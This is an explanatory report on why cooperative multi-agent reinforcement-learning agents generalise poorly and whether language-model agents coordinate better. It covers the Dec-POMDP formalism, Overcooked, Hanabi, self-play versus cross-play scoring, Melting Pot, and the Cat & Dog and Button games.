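# Why cooperative agents trained by reinforcement learning generalise poorly across tasks, and whether language-model agents do better

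## How the two kinds of agent are built and scored

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far. Researchers mostly study these agents in games, in preparation for robots, self-driving cars and software assistants that will have to work with people and with one another.

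Cooperative agents trained by reinforcement learning can work very well with the partners and in the environment they trained with, but they often fail when either changes. The main alternative is an agent built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Many researchers expect language-model agents to adapt better to new partners and tasks, because they start with broad knowledge and can read a description of a game before playing it. The two kinds of agent are built very differently, and researchers score both with measures designed for only one of them, so testing that expectation requires some shared vocabulary.

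### The game model, in a kitchen

Research on both kinds of agent describes a cooperative task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The name packs in three assumptions: each agent picks its own actions, no agent need see the whole situation, and what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agents' actions. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, build the model from these parts (the letters here differ slightly from theirs):

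- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, and $n$ agents;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$, so that the team's joint action at step $t$ is $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)$;
- for each agent, an observation function that determines what it receives in a given state, $o_t^i = O^i(s_t)$;
- a transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state;
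- one reward function $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ for the whole team;
- a distribution over starting states, a number of steps $H$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Agent $i$ acts on its history $\tau_t^i$, the list of everything it has observed and done up to step $t$. Its policy $\pi^i(a \mid \tau_t^i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The policies of all the agents together form a joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and its value is the expected return

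$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

The most common test bed for cooperative agents is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup earns 20 points, and an episode lasts 400 steps, so a score of 200 means the cooks served ten soups in that time. A cook has six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing.

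Suppose the pot holds two onions. Cook 1 faces the pot holding a third onion, and cook 2 stands empty-handed at the dish dispenser. The state includes this arrangement, both cooks' positions and directions, and whatever lies on the counters. Both cooks choose "interact". Under the transition function, the third onion goes into the pot, the 20-step timer starts, and cook 2 gets a dish. The reward for this step is zero. Some 20 steps later, cook 2 can collect the soup and deliver it. The team receives 20 points on delivery, whichever cook did the work. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting in training, a delivery at step 50 counts for $20 \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 12 points, so earlier deliveries are worth more. Published Overcooked scores usually add up the points without the discount.

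Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, called layouts. Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the work. In Coordination Ring, both cooks have to travel round a loop without meeting head-on. Forced Coordination puts them in separate areas, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the fast solution is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

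In this original version both cooks see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) is designed as a harder test of coordination, in which each cook sees only the cells around it, two in each direction in the main experiments. There are several ingredients, and an indicator block shows which recipe the team must cook. A cook near the indicator can see the recipe, but one near the pots may have to work it out from what the other cook does. The policy also needs its past observations, so that a cook can remember the recipe after walking away from the indicator. Starting positions are random. In the main experiments a wrong delivery deducts 20 points, so some scores on this benchmark are negative.

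The randomness matters as much as the limited view. Gessler and colleagues explain that if the starting state and the transitions involve no chance, a team can reach the best possible score by following a fixed list of moves, regardless of what the agents see.

### Hanabi

The other main test game is Hanabi, a card game built around hidden information. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a benchmark for cooperative AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. Two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

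On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in one teammate's hand, which uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card goes on the table, and if it does not continue its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card.

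A Hanabi team scores one point for every card in the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Much of the early research instead counted the cards played up to that point, and so do some recent evaluations of language models, as Chirra and colleagues note. Two Hanabi averages are therefore comparable only if lost games were scored the same way in both.

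Players have too few hints to describe every card fully. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game: the eight initial tokens, four from completed stacks and at most 17 from discards. Telling a player both the colour and the rank of a card normally takes two hints, and there are 25 cards to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points to a single red card early in the game, the teammate probably means that it can be played now. Such a reading is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if all the partners use it.

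### Making an RL agent

In this report, an RL agent is one whose policy is a neural network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, with no language pretraining. Typical examples are the kitchen agents of Carroll and colleagues, who trained a separate agent for each layout.

The network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so its first policy is close to random. It takes the state of the kitchen as a stack of 20 grids, each marking one feature, such as where the player stands or which objects are on the counters. It outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Training uses self-play, in which copies of the same agent fill both roles. Thirty kitchens run in parallel, and the program records every observation, action and reward.

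Two cooks moving at random almost never deliver a soup, so they would have almost no reward to learn from. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave small extra rewards for useful actions, such as putting an onion in the pot or picking up a dish while soup is cooking. They reduced these to zero over the first few million training steps, after which only deliveries were rewarded.

After each batch of experience the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$. In its simplest form the change is

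$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_t)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $A_t$, the advantage, is the reward that followed an action minus the reward the agent had predicted at that point. The update makes actions more probable if they turned out better than predicted and less probable if they turned out worse. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far one round of updates can usefully shift the probability of any action, and adds a small bonus for randomness so that the policy does not settle too early. The new policy then plays another batch of games with itself, and the cycle repeats.

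Some Hanabi agents learn values instead of adjusting probabilities directly. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, start from this family of methods. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training shrinks the squared error

$$\left(Q_\theta(s,a) - \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a')\right)\right)^2,$$

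where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $\theta'$ an older copy of the weights that keeps the target steady. In words, the estimate for now should equal the reward just received plus the best estimate for what comes next. Outside training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Since a Hanabi player cannot see the full state, practical versions feed the network the player's history instead.

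The amount of training varies widely. Gessler and colleagues used 10 million steps per self-play run in the original kitchens and 30 million in their new coordination layouts. In Hanabi, where a step is one player's turn, Bard and colleagues trained one agent for 100 million steps, which took about seven days on a single graphics processor. They trained each agent of another kind for 20 billion steps. They estimated that a group of 30 took 100 years of processor time, though they thought this figure was probably too high.

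When training ends, the developers freeze the weights, so the way the agent reacts to partners no longer changes, even when it meets a new one. It can still respond to what a partner does, because its policy takes in the partner's visible behaviour, and many networks have a memory that carries information from one step to the next.

### Making a text agent or a code agent

A language model also starts with random weights, but it learns from text. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a document, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct fragment more probable. The documents include a huge range of books, websites and computer code. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, partly by reinforcement learning. Hardly any of this training concerns the particular game in which a researcher later tests the model,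 though the training text does include descriptions of popular games.

A researcher turns the language model into a player by giving it a written description of the game, without changing its weights. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the model "learns" about the task only by processing this text, and they distinguish two ways to get a policy from the model.

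A text agent chooses each move in a separate call to the model. The input contains the rules, the agent's role and a written account of its history, and the output is an action. Hayler and colleagues give an example from a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees an animal that a wall hides from Bob, who has to guess which animal it is. Alice can switch on a light, leave it off, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. The text for Alice's turn contains these rules, her role, the fact that there is a cat on her side, and the names of the legal actions. The model writes some reasoning and then the name of an action, in this case removing the wall. Software extracts the name and carries out the move. The text for Bob's turn then includes the facts that the wall is gone and a cat is visible. The model guesses "cat", which earns 10 points, so the team finishes with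 5.

The software around the model is called its scaffold. It supplies the prompts and any memory or tools, and translates between text and game actions. Some scaffolds give the model little more than the rules, while others track the game state for it or work out what a hint implies, so a score measures the combined performance of the model and its scaffold.

To build a code agent, the model reads the rules and writes a program that covers all the roles, and the program then plays without further calls to the model. Hayler and colleagues had the model write its program in one go. Chirra and colleagues gave their models a full programming workspace and up to two hours. The workspace held a description of the rules, observations and actions, a template for the policy, and tools for running test games. It did not contain the game's source code, and the tools gave no internet access. The model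 could write a policy, play it against itself, look at the results and revise, but it had to log the hypothesis behind each revision. At the end it picked the version it judged most likely to work with independently written partners.

As with any policy in a Dec-POMDP, each player's part of the finished program receives only that player's observations and a private memory. Like a trained network, the program is fixed once play begins, so it can adapt to a partner only if the model wrote code for doing so. A text agent can instead reason afresh about its partner at every move, but this requires a slow and expensive model call each time.

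### Self-play and cross-play

For scoring, Chirra and colleagues treat both reinforcement learning and program-writing as procedures that take a game and return a joint policy. Both involve chance, so running either again gives a different policy. In reinforcement learning, the chance comes from a random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the random choices in training. For a code agent, a new run is a fresh session with no access to earlier ones. In their experiments, each of these runs also received a differently worded prompt.

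The self-play score of a joint policy is simply its return, $J(\boldsymbol{\pi})$. Cross-play takes the parts of two joint policies that came from separate runs and makes them play together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the formulas for two players. Write $J_{ij}$ for the return when run $i$ supplies the policy for role 1 and run $j$ the policy for role 2, so that $J_{ii}$ is the self-play score of run $i$. The cross-play score of a pair is the average over the two ways of sharing out the roles:

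$$\mathrm{XP}_{ij} = \frac{J_{ij} + J_{ji}}{2}.$$

Over $S$ runs, the averages are

$$\overline{\mathrm{SP}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J_{ii}, \qquad \overline{\mathrm{XP}} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{XP}_{ij},$$

and the SP–XP gap is $\overline{\mathrm{SP}} - \overline{\mathrm{XP}}$. The following matrix shows how to read these off. The numbers are invented; each stands for the average score of many kitchen episodes.

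| Invented scores | Run A as cook 2 | Run B as cook 2 | Run C as cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A as cook 1** | 200 | 40 | 180 |
| **Run B as cook 1** | 60 | 220 | 20 |
| **Run C as cook 1** | 160 | 20 | 210 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average (200 + 220 + 210) / 3 = 210. The other six cells are cross-play scores, which average 480 / 6 = 80, so the gap is 130 points. A pair's score is the average of the two cells in which its agents swap roles. A and B score (40 + 60) / 2 = 50, A and C score 170, and B and C score 20. A and C therefore do almost as well as if they had trained together, while B, which has the best self-play score, does poorly with both. The average of 80 doesn't describe any of the three pairs well, so the full matrix is worth reading when a paper includes it.

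Two cooks that never deliver a soup have a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't by itself show that agents cooperate well. A large gap can arise because the agents follow different conventions or because one leads the other into a situation it never met in training, and the size of the gap doesn't distinguish between these causes. One weak run also lowers the score in every cell of its row and column. Because the cells are therefore not independent measurements, Wolski and colleagues compute their error margins from pairings that use each run only once.

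Cross-play simulates playing with unfamiliar partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) framed the underlying problem, zero-shot coordination, as one for designers. Several teams build agents separately, and may agree beforehand on a general training method but not on how to play. Their agents then play together for the first time when they are tested. Bard and colleagues had proposed an easier test for Hanabi, in which an agent observes ten games among its future teammates before joining them.

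Pairing runs of one method takes much less effort than recruiting rival teams or human players, but it is an easier test because the runs share their code and settings. Chirra and colleagues call a high score on it necessary but not sufficient. Wolski and colleagues checked one method in one game and found that varying the implementation details made no meaningful difference. For a more realistic partner, studies use held-out agents, which played no part in training. These may be programs that follow human conventions, networks trained to imitate recorded human games, or people.

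The terms self-play and cross-play shift in meaning for language-model agents. A code agent fits the original definitions well, because one program corresponds to one training run, and researchers can pair programs written by the same model or by different models. A text agent has no joint policy. Hayler and colleagues call it self-play when the same model, with the same instructions, takes both roles in separate calls. The two roles have not been trained together over millions of games, as the two halves of an RL agent's joint policy have, so the calls may well settle on different conventions. Self-play is therefore a harder test for a text agent than the name suggests, and the gap between its self-play and cross-play scores is not directly comparable with an RL agent's.

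## What generalising means here, and the argument step by step

Cross-play changes only the partner. Both agents still play in the kitchen they trained in, under the same rules, so a perfect cross-play score doesn't show how well they would play in a kitchen with the pot in another corner. Researchers use "generalise" for all such changes, although an agent can cope with one and fail at another.

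### Partner, layout and task

Write $J(\pi, \rho; m, g)$ for the expected return when an agent with policy $\pi$ plays with a partner whose policy is $\rho$, in layout $m$ of game $g$. The game fixes the rules: the actions, the observations, the transition function and the reward. The layout fixes the starting situation, including the map. Suppose the agent trained in layout $m_0$ of game $g_0$ with a familiar partner $\rho_0$, which in self-play is a copy of itself. Each kind of test then averages over a different distribution:

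- partner shift draws unfamiliar partners from a distribution $\mathcal{P}$ and keeps the rest: $\mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \rho; m_0, g_0)\right]$;
- layout shift draws new maps or starting situations from $\mathcal{M}$: $\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J(\pi, \rho_0; m, g_0)\right]$;
- task shift draws new games from $\mathcal{G}$, each with a starting situation $m_g$ of its own: $\mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{G}}\left[J(\pi, \rho_0; m_g, g)\right]$.

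A new map counts as a new starting situation because the positions of walls and pots are part of the state, even though they never change during an episode. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) define environments this way, with the same transitions and reward in every kitchen. They call each kitchen a "task", so their "novel tasks" are new layouts of one game.

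The partner, too, is part of the world the agent acts in. If a partner reacts only to the current state, the agent in effect faces the transition function

$$P_\rho(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where $b$ is the partner's action. A new partner therefore changes the agent's environment, as Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, point out.

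We keep the shifts apart because an agent can handle one shift without handling another. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a small foraging game in which two agents must reach the same goal square and stay there. Agents trained with varied partners but fixed goals failed when the goals moved. Those trained with varied goals, but only with copies of themselves, coped with moved goals but did worse with unfamiliar partners.

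### Cases near the borders

Rotating a kitchen by 90 degrees is a layout shift because it doesn't change the rules. Jha and colleagues describe what the agent has to do as a simple mapping from left and right to up and down. The mapping is simple for a person, but training in one kitchen doesn't require a network to learn it. Rotation also turns a five-by-four kitchen into a four-by-five one, which changes the shape of the input unless the designers pad it. The difficulty depends on the agent's controls. If an agent moves "forward" and "left" relative to the direction it faces, and its field of view turns with it, a rotated kitchen looks much the same as before.

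*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) includes a similar test. Agents train in a cramped kitchen with the pot at the top and the serving area at the bottom, then play in the same kitchen turned upside down. Their teammates also change, so a low score cannot be attributed to the map alone.

Moving an agent from two-player to five-player Hanabi is a task shift, even though a human player would hardly call it a new game. The agent gets three more teammates, which alone would be a partner shift, but its possible moves also change. With two players, each holds five cards and has 20 possible moves: play or discard any of five cards, or hint at any of five colours or five ranks. With five players, each holds four cards and has four teammates to hint to, which makes $4 + 4 + 4 \times 10 = 48$ moves. A network with 20 outputs cannot express most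 of them.

A new recipe in a known kitchen can be either a task shift or a layout shift. In the original Overcooked, agents can't observe which soup earns points. If the designers start rewarding a different soup, the reward function changes while everything the agents can see stays the same, so this is a task shift. In OvercookedV2, the recipe is part of the state, and agents are rewarded for delivering whatever the indicator shows. A recipe kept out of training is then only a new starting state, which is formally a layout shift.

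Designers can always move a rule into the state like this, by adding a description of the current game to what the agent observes, so the border between layout shift and task shift depends partly on how they define the game. For the agent, it matters more whether the changed feature varied during training and whether its observations reveal the change.

### Why most of the evidence is about partners

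Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked. Nearly all of them vary the partner but keep the kitchen the same, and only a handful train agents across several environments.

This is partly due to how the field posed its problem. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged researchers to build agents that could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. Zero-shot coordination, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues later framed it, also changes the partner while keeping the game fixed. New partners are also easier to produce than new environments. Another training run is enough to produce a partner, whereas Leibo and colleagues compare building one new test environment to designing a new computer game. A general claim that RL agents do not generalise therefore rests mostly on tests with new partners in familiar environments.

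Melting Pot, the test suite that Leibo and colleagues built at DeepMind, covers a much wider range of games but keeps the same restriction. Its designers call the physical part of a game (the map, the objects and the rules of physics) the substrate. The agents under test, the focal population, may train on the substrate without limit. For the test, they share it with a background population that they have never met. The score is the average return of the $m$ focal players alone:

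$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

In one game from *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), sixteen players plant and eat berries. Berries of a colour ripen faster the more of that colour there is, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but each player prefers a particular one. In one test, four focal players who prefer red join twelve background players who plant green, and to do well they have to go along with green. In other tests, the focal players are the majority and have to accommodate a few visitors. The suite grew from 21 substrates and about 85 tests in 2021 to more than 50 substrates and 250 tests in the second version. Most of its games give each player a separate reward, so they also test how agents handle conflicts of interest, which don't arise in a shared-reward game like Overcooked.

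Leibo and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion steps and found that some had overfitted to the players they trained with. In a version of the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others cooperate too, agents trained on the group's average reward did about as well in training as self-interested agents. With unfamiliar players, some of them scored closer to the level of random play. They had met only cooperators in training, and defectors could exploit them.

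In the suite's cooking games, no agent in the 2021 experiments beat random play even with its training partners, so those scores show that the agents failed to learn, not how well they generalise. In one set of cooking tests in the second version, an agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agent stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered with them.

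A public contest in 2023 used four of the games and 51 hidden tests. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best existing baseline. However, the winner had written separate rules by hand for each game, including a route-finding routine and a way to tell its own agents from the background players. Many high-ranking entries left the background players with poor returns. In one recording, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory.

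Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-analysed the results by estimating each entry's social abilities from its scores and from labels of the abilities each test required. The top entries were more likely to score well on tests that required no cooperative ability, and some low-scoring entries were better cooperators. The organisers also suspected that the hidden tests resembled the practice ones more than intended. Beating the baseline was therefore weak evidence of skill with unfamiliar partners.

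Melting Pot does not test layout shift or task shift because Agapiou and colleagues wanted to isolate the social side of generalisation. The organisers planned the next contest around language-model agents and a text-based simulator called Concordia. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), that contest varied the partners and the social situation.

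### Reusing a policy and rerunning a procedure

Leibo and colleagues state that a policy trained on one substrate (game) cannot be used on another, since the observations and actions may differ. So they evaluate the training procedure, which takes any substrate and returns a population of agents for it. Reinforcement learning is already general in this sense, because they ran the same three algorithms on all 21 games.

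Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a procedure that takes a game and returns a policy. One can train once and reuse the frozen result in a new game $g$, or run the procedure again:

$$\text{reuse: } J(\pi_{g_0}, \rho; m, g), \quad \pi_{g_0} \sim \mathcal{L}(g_0); \qquad \text{rerun: } J(\pi_g, \rho; m, g), \quad \pi_g \sim \mathcal{L}(g).$$

*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), observes that papers often use "generalization" without specifying whether an agent succeeded at once, after further training, or after training from scratch. The survey proposes separate terms for the adaptability of a learning method and that of a trained policy. The distinction matters even more for language models, because what counts as "the agent" differs from one design to the next.

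| What meets the new game | What stays fixed | What happens before play |
|---|---|---|
| A trained RL network | The network's weights | Nothing |
| An RL training procedure | The algorithm | A new training run in a simulator |
| A finished program | The code | Nothing |
| A code agent | The language model and its tools | The model reads the rules, then writes and tests a new program |
| A text agent | The language model | The model reads the rules |

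A code agent that starts afresh on every game should be compared with a new RL training run, not with a frozen network, because Chirra and colleagues treat the whole coding session as a learning procedure. The fair comparison for a frozen network is a finished program moved unchanged to another game, which may fail just as badly.

A text agent is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed, like the network's, so one can call it a single policy that reads the game's description as part of its input. Hayler and colleagues instead treat one generation by the model as the analogue of a training run. Both descriptions fit, but they lead to different fair comparisons. Under the first, the text agent should be compared with an RL network that also receives a description of the game, and under the second, with a fresh training run.

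Even two reruns can differ in the time and training they need. Jha and colleagues train for three billion steps, and Zhang and colleagues needed about a day on graphics processors for each of two training stages. A coding session in Chirra and colleagues' experiments took at most two hours, but the model had already been through an enormous amount of pretraining and received the rules in words. The relevant comparison depends on the use. A household robot that enters an unfamiliar kitchen has no time for three billion practice steps, so its frozen policy has to work, whereas a team building a player for one card game can train again.

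### The argument that RL agents should fail

The usual explanation for poor transfer concerns frozen policies. Researchers give it in pieces, which fit together as follows:

1. Self-play rewards an agent for fitting one narrow distribution of partners and situations.
2. Within that distribution, rules that hold nowhere else are enough for a top score.
3. The policy's input does not state which game the agent is in.
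4. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

If all four premises hold, an agent that meets a new partner, map or game keeps applying its old rules, is not told what has changed and cannot retrain. Jha and colleagues hold the first two premises, arguing that agents trained on one kitchen must train again whenever it changes slightly, even if they trained with many partners. Chirra and colleagues make a similar point about conventions, which they call highly specialised yet arbitrary. The other two premises describe common set-ups. In Melting Pot, for example, agents have to discover the rules by exploring and cannot learn during the test.

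Jha and colleagues designed a small game that shows how little an agent may need to learn. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. They lose a point for every step. If the squares never move, the rule "red goes up, blue goes down" works perfectly, but it fails with a partner that learned the reverse. An agent trained with varied partners can learn the better rule of going up if the other goes down and down if the other goes up, though that rule still depends on where the squares are.

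The example also shows a gap in the argument. A narrow rule may be enough, but the agent may learn a different one. The rule "go to whichever green square your partner leaves free" is also compatible with the reward, and it would still work after both changes. The argument therefore also assumes that training tends to find the narrow rule first, which only experiments can settle. An agent that trained in one kitchen with one partner, and then did equally well with strangers in other kitchens, would be evidence against that assumption.

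Narrow training would be the wrong explanation if agents trained on broad distributions failed just as badly. But a distribution can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. Zhang and colleagues trained a group of agents in self-play across many generated kitchens, and the agents still disagreed about what to do. In Counter Circuit, some agents holding an onion just below the right-hand pot preferred to walk left, while others preferred to turn towards the pot.

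Most Overcooked agents are not told the task in their input, but agents trained by reinforcement learning can be. In a 2023 competition on Neural MMO, an online world with many players, participants trained policies that received a goal as part of their input. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Suárez, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reports that these policies generalised to goals, maps and opponents absent from training, and that the best scored four times as high as the organisers' baseline. This suggests that poor generalisation is not inherent to reinforcement learning. However, the goals all came from one game world, so the result is not evidence that an agent can generalise to an arbitrary new game.

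An agent with fixed weights can also adapt to its partner during an episode. Zhang and colleagues examined an agent that had trained with partners of varying skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, apparently relying on the partner to finish a soup as well. With a poorly trained partner, it chose the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would cook. A simple classifier could predict the partner's level of training from the agent's internal state, and its accuracy improved as the episode went on. However, the agent adapted only to differences in partner skill, which had varied in its training.

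### The argument that language models should do better

The rival view also has four parts:

1. Pretraining has already covered a very wide range of tasks.
2. A text can tell the model what the new game is.
3. Models that share so much human knowledge will choose the same conventions.
4. A model can reason about its partner and adjust.

Pretraining and the written rules are supposed to help agents deal with new games and maps, while shared knowledge and reasoning are supposed to help them deal with new partners. Hayler and colleagues set out much of this case to test it. They note that the words in a description also give partners something to coordinate on, such as the only red arrow. Their results made them doubtful about the claim for new partners. Chirra and colleagues are the most optimistic. They think progress in general-purpose models has been enough to solve coordination problems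 that the field expected to need new algorithms, at least when the models write programs.

Broad pretraining would be a poor explanation of the models' success if they did well only in games whose solutions they had read. This is a real concern because Overcooked and Hanabi are both popular. Chirra and colleagues therefore asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six OvercookedV2 layouts in their tests. It could not name any, although its programs had outscored every earlier method on them. This check is weak because a model may know a layout without knowing its name, and testing on new layouts is a better check.

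The wording of a game's description can mislead a model even when it states the rules correctly. Hayler and colleagues tested this with Cat & Dog, in which Alice can signal with a light or pay to remove the wall. They changed "light on" and "light off" to a red and a blue light, and separately translated the whole description into German. Both changes altered the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. With coloured lights, the GPT models paid to remove the wall more often, while the smaller Qwen3-14B did so less often and ended the game more often.

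Shared conventions should be easiest to find between copies of one model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested such copies in one-shot games without communication. It compared their scores with those at the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The copies beat this baseline in most two-player games, especially when success meant choosing the same action. Larger teams were far less reliable, and larger models were not consistently better.

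Hayler and colleagues found a sharper failure when they told models in Cat & Dog that the partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent. In the remaining cases it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. The model behaved as if it and its partner already shared a convention, although they did not.

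The claim about reasoning would fail if models that could solve a problem alone could not solve it together. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. A model working alone received two maps that each hid about half the cells but together showed the whole maze. When two copies of a model worked together, each received one of the maps, and they had to agree on every move in conversation. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs, although the pairs had the same information. Two copies of Grok-3, for example, confused each other because one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. Stronger models such as o3 often began by defining their coordinates.

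These models date from 2025. Results from November 2026 are mixed on whether greater capability closes the gap. Chirra and colleagues found that more capable models wrote programs that worked better with independently written partners. But in Hayler and colleagues' tests of text agents, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option in Cat & Dog far less often than GPT-5.2.

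## New partners: incompatible conventions and unfamiliar situations

The two main causes of a large SP–XP gap, conflicting conventions and unfamiliar situations, need different remedies. More varied practice helps with unfamiliar situations but does not resolve conflicting conventions, because agents may misread each other even in familiar situations.

### Conflicting conventions: Cat & Dog

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced Cat & Dog as a minimal example of conflicting conventions. As before, Alice can signal with the light, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can either guess or end the game and earn half a point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong guess loses 10.

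Using the light loses the team no points, so a pair that practises together does best by using it as a code. "On" can mean dog and "off" cat, or the reverse. Both codes score equally well, and training settles on one by chance. The table shows the team's score for each combination, assuming that Bob names the animal whenever he can see it.

| | Bob reads "on" as dog | Bob reads "on" as cat |
|---|---|---|
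| **Alice turns the light on for a dog** | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice turns the light on for a cat** | −10 | 10 |
| **Alice removes the wall** | 5 | 5 |

In self-play the two agents learn the same code and score 10, so they have no reason to accept the 5-point penalty for removing the wall. Agents from separate runs have matching codes only half the time, so they score (10 − 10) / 2 = 0 on average. Removing the wall guarantees a score of 10 − 5 = 5, whichever code Bob has learned.

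Signalling would be worth the risk only if nearly everyone chose the same code. If a fraction $p$ of training runs adopt the first code, the average cross-play score is

$$10\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] - 10 \cdot 2p(1-p) = 10(2p-1)^2,$$

which exceeds 5 only when $p$ is above about 0.85 or below about 0.15.

Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents in self-play, then swapped partners between the pairs. About half of the combinations scored 10 and the rest scored −10. With an unfamiliar partner, Alice should remove the wall, and Bob should end the game if he sees only a light. Hayler and colleagues judge language models by the same standard.

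### Unfamiliar situations: the Button Game

Gessler and colleagues changed Cat & Dog so that the players no longer need a code. Alice sees the animal and presses one of $N$ buttons, numbered from 0. Button $a$ lights bulb $2a$ if the animal is a cat and bulb $2a+1$ if it is a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, again scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat and an odd-numbered one a dog, so Bob can play perfectly with any partner.

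Self-play agents still fail with partners they didn't train with. Suppose there are four buttons and Alice settles on button 2. From then on, Bob sees only bulbs 4 and 5, and he learns the right answer for each. A new Alice who prefers button 0 lights bulb 0 or 1, and Bob has had almost no training on either. If he guesses right half the time, the pair's average score is zero. The average is also zero in Cat & Dog, so we can't tell from the score which problem caused the failure.

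Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob had seen every bulb, and he scored perfectly with all ten self-play Alices. The same training would not solve Cat & Dog, because a random Alice's light carries no information about the animal, so Bob could learn only to end the game.

The comparison suggests that researchers could tell the two causes apart by letting agents practise in more situations, but never with their future partners. If the gap closes, unfamiliar situations were probably responsible. If it stays open and each agent plays well with its own training partner, the agents probably have conflicting conventions.

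### Which problem occurs in Overcooked?

The early results in Overcooked could not separate the effects of incompatible conventions from those of unfamiliar situations. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play agents could beat human experts at games such as Go, despite never training with humans, because an opponent's mistake in a two-player competitive game can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the agent's plan depends on perfect play. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a branch that should earn 8 points, but its partner makes the wrong move and they get 1.

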